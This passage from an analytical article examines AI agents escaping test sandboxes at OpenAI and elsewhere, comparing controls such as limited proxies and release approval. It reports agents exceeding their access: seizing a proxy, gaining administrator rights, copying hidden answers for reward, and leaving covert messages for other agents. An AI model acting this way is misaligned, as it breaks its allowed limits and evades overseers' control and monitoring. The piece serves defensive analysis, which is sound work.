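| Short-lived publishing tokens | Does not help: the agents published no package with a stolen token | Does not help: the model could get new tokens for its own account | Stops: the token would have expired before 17 February | Does not help: Codex already used them | Slows: fewer tokens to find, but a running job can still lose one |
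| Human release approval | Does not help: the route involved no release | Does not help: the model would approve its own package | Stops: npm holds the version until a maintainer approves it | Slows: the plan already relied on fooling a maintainer | Stops: infected versions wait for a person, who must not approve them by mistake |

It takes at least three controls to get a "stops" in all five columns: the limited proxy for the two laboratories' tests, separate build caches for Cline and Codex, and release approval for the worms. Banning every shared writable store would also cover Cline and Codex, but few build systems could work that way.

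Where a control is placed matters as much as whether it exists. OpenAI's agents took over the proxy itself, so they could have edited a list of permitted registries in its settings. The registry has to enforce approval, because anyone with a stolen token could bypass the approval step in Cline's build system.

Some cases fall outside the table because nobody needed to plant code or release anything. In GitLost, the agent published a private file in a comment it was allowed to make, and Docker's proxy sent a real key to an address the developer had never approved. Limiting what may leave a system and where each credential may be sent would have helped in these cases.

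Jason Keirstead, the chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, proposes a stricter arrangement than a limited proxy. He told The Stack that agents should ask outside operators, human or AI, to put the packages in a read-only location, and he called a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary" for this purpose. His design blocks both paths, because the agent can neither write to the store nor make a connected server fetch something for it. It suits a test whose packages someone can list beforehand. In a large training run with thousands of different tasks, people could not keep up with the requests, and an AI operator with internet access would be another connected system that agents could trick into acting for them.

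### Poor sandboxes, rewarded habits and missed alerts

Several security specialists blamed the Hugging Face break-in on the sandbox. In IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos says the test should have run in an environment completely cut off from the internet. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, calls OpenAI "maybe a little sloppy with their evals". The head of Coder argues in TechRadar that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox.

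A lot of evidence supports them. The May message board didn't depend on a flaw, and neither did Claude's connection to the internet. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off the models' usual guardrails (Fortune, 2026). Better construction has limits, though. OpenAI blocked the known weak points when it rebuilt its package server on 6 July, but agents reached the internet again within two days through a previously unknown flaw.

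A poor sandbox also doesn't explain why only some models leave it. AISI gave seven models the same open connection in July, and only two acted outside the exercise. According to GitLab, one agent noted that attacking outside systems was beyond its instructions and carried on. Alan Woodward of the University of Surrey was therefore too generous when he told Scientific American that the model at OpenAI had not gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it."

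OpenAI's own review points to training. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, and could only send inputs to the hidden program and compare the outputs. A flaw in the set-up let the agent write files where the original was stored. It used this access to copy the answer, and the training process rewarded the agent for doing so. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser ran with administrator rights, used them to gain control of the machine and changed the time. Both are examples of the rewarded probing that increased during one of the main model's training runs.

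The message boards seem to have a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. In some training runs without the tool, agents left notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid or to test a system. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data between tasks, rose sharply.

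This evidence deserves weight because it reflects badly on OpenAI, which published it. But OpenAI searched the records after the fact, knowing what it was looking for, and a rising trend in one run does not show how much of July's behaviour came from training. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, makes the general point more strongly in KRDO, saying that AI models consider the consequences of their actions only if somebody trains them to. OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier that took a rare combination of circumstances, but that is hard to reconcile with the similar incidents at Anthropic and AISI.

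The training explanation and the sandbox explanation overlap. In both of OpenAI's examples, the training environment gave the agent more access than its task needed, through a writable folder in one and an overprivileged browser in the other. The agent found the extra access, and training rewarded it for doing so. A badly built training sandbox can therefore help produce an agent that later attacks a better one.

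Other critics stress the alerts that nobody acted on. At Hugging Face the agents carried out about 17,600 actions in four and a half days, most of which failed. The Next Web reports that the company's tools combined these into a sign of an attack but did not raise the alarm strongly enough to reach a person in time. Kyle Ryan of the security company Pensar called the episode "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense". Dan Guido of the security company Trail of Bits thinks the hard part may now be distinguishing the real attack from the noise.

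OpenAI also had chances to intervene on 27 June and 5 July. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though the people who investigated on 27 June had described it. Willison understands how a company could miss a few agents leaving messages in file names. That is a fair defence for the spring, when the messages were rare, but a weak one for July, when the board's part of the server held millions of entries. A package proxy is also a good place to monitor for suspicious activity. GitLab describes a proxy's normal traffic as monotonous, so long connections, repeated requests for missing packages or any call to an administration function should stand out.

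Stopping the ExploitGym runs for good on 27 June would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face two weeks later. Alerts are much less useful against the npm worms, which can spread faster than anyone could respond. People launched those attacks, so training doesn't explain them. Excess reach is the only cause that appears in all five columns of the table. A company that trains agents should start reducing it in the training environments, because that also keeps training from rewarding agents for using it.
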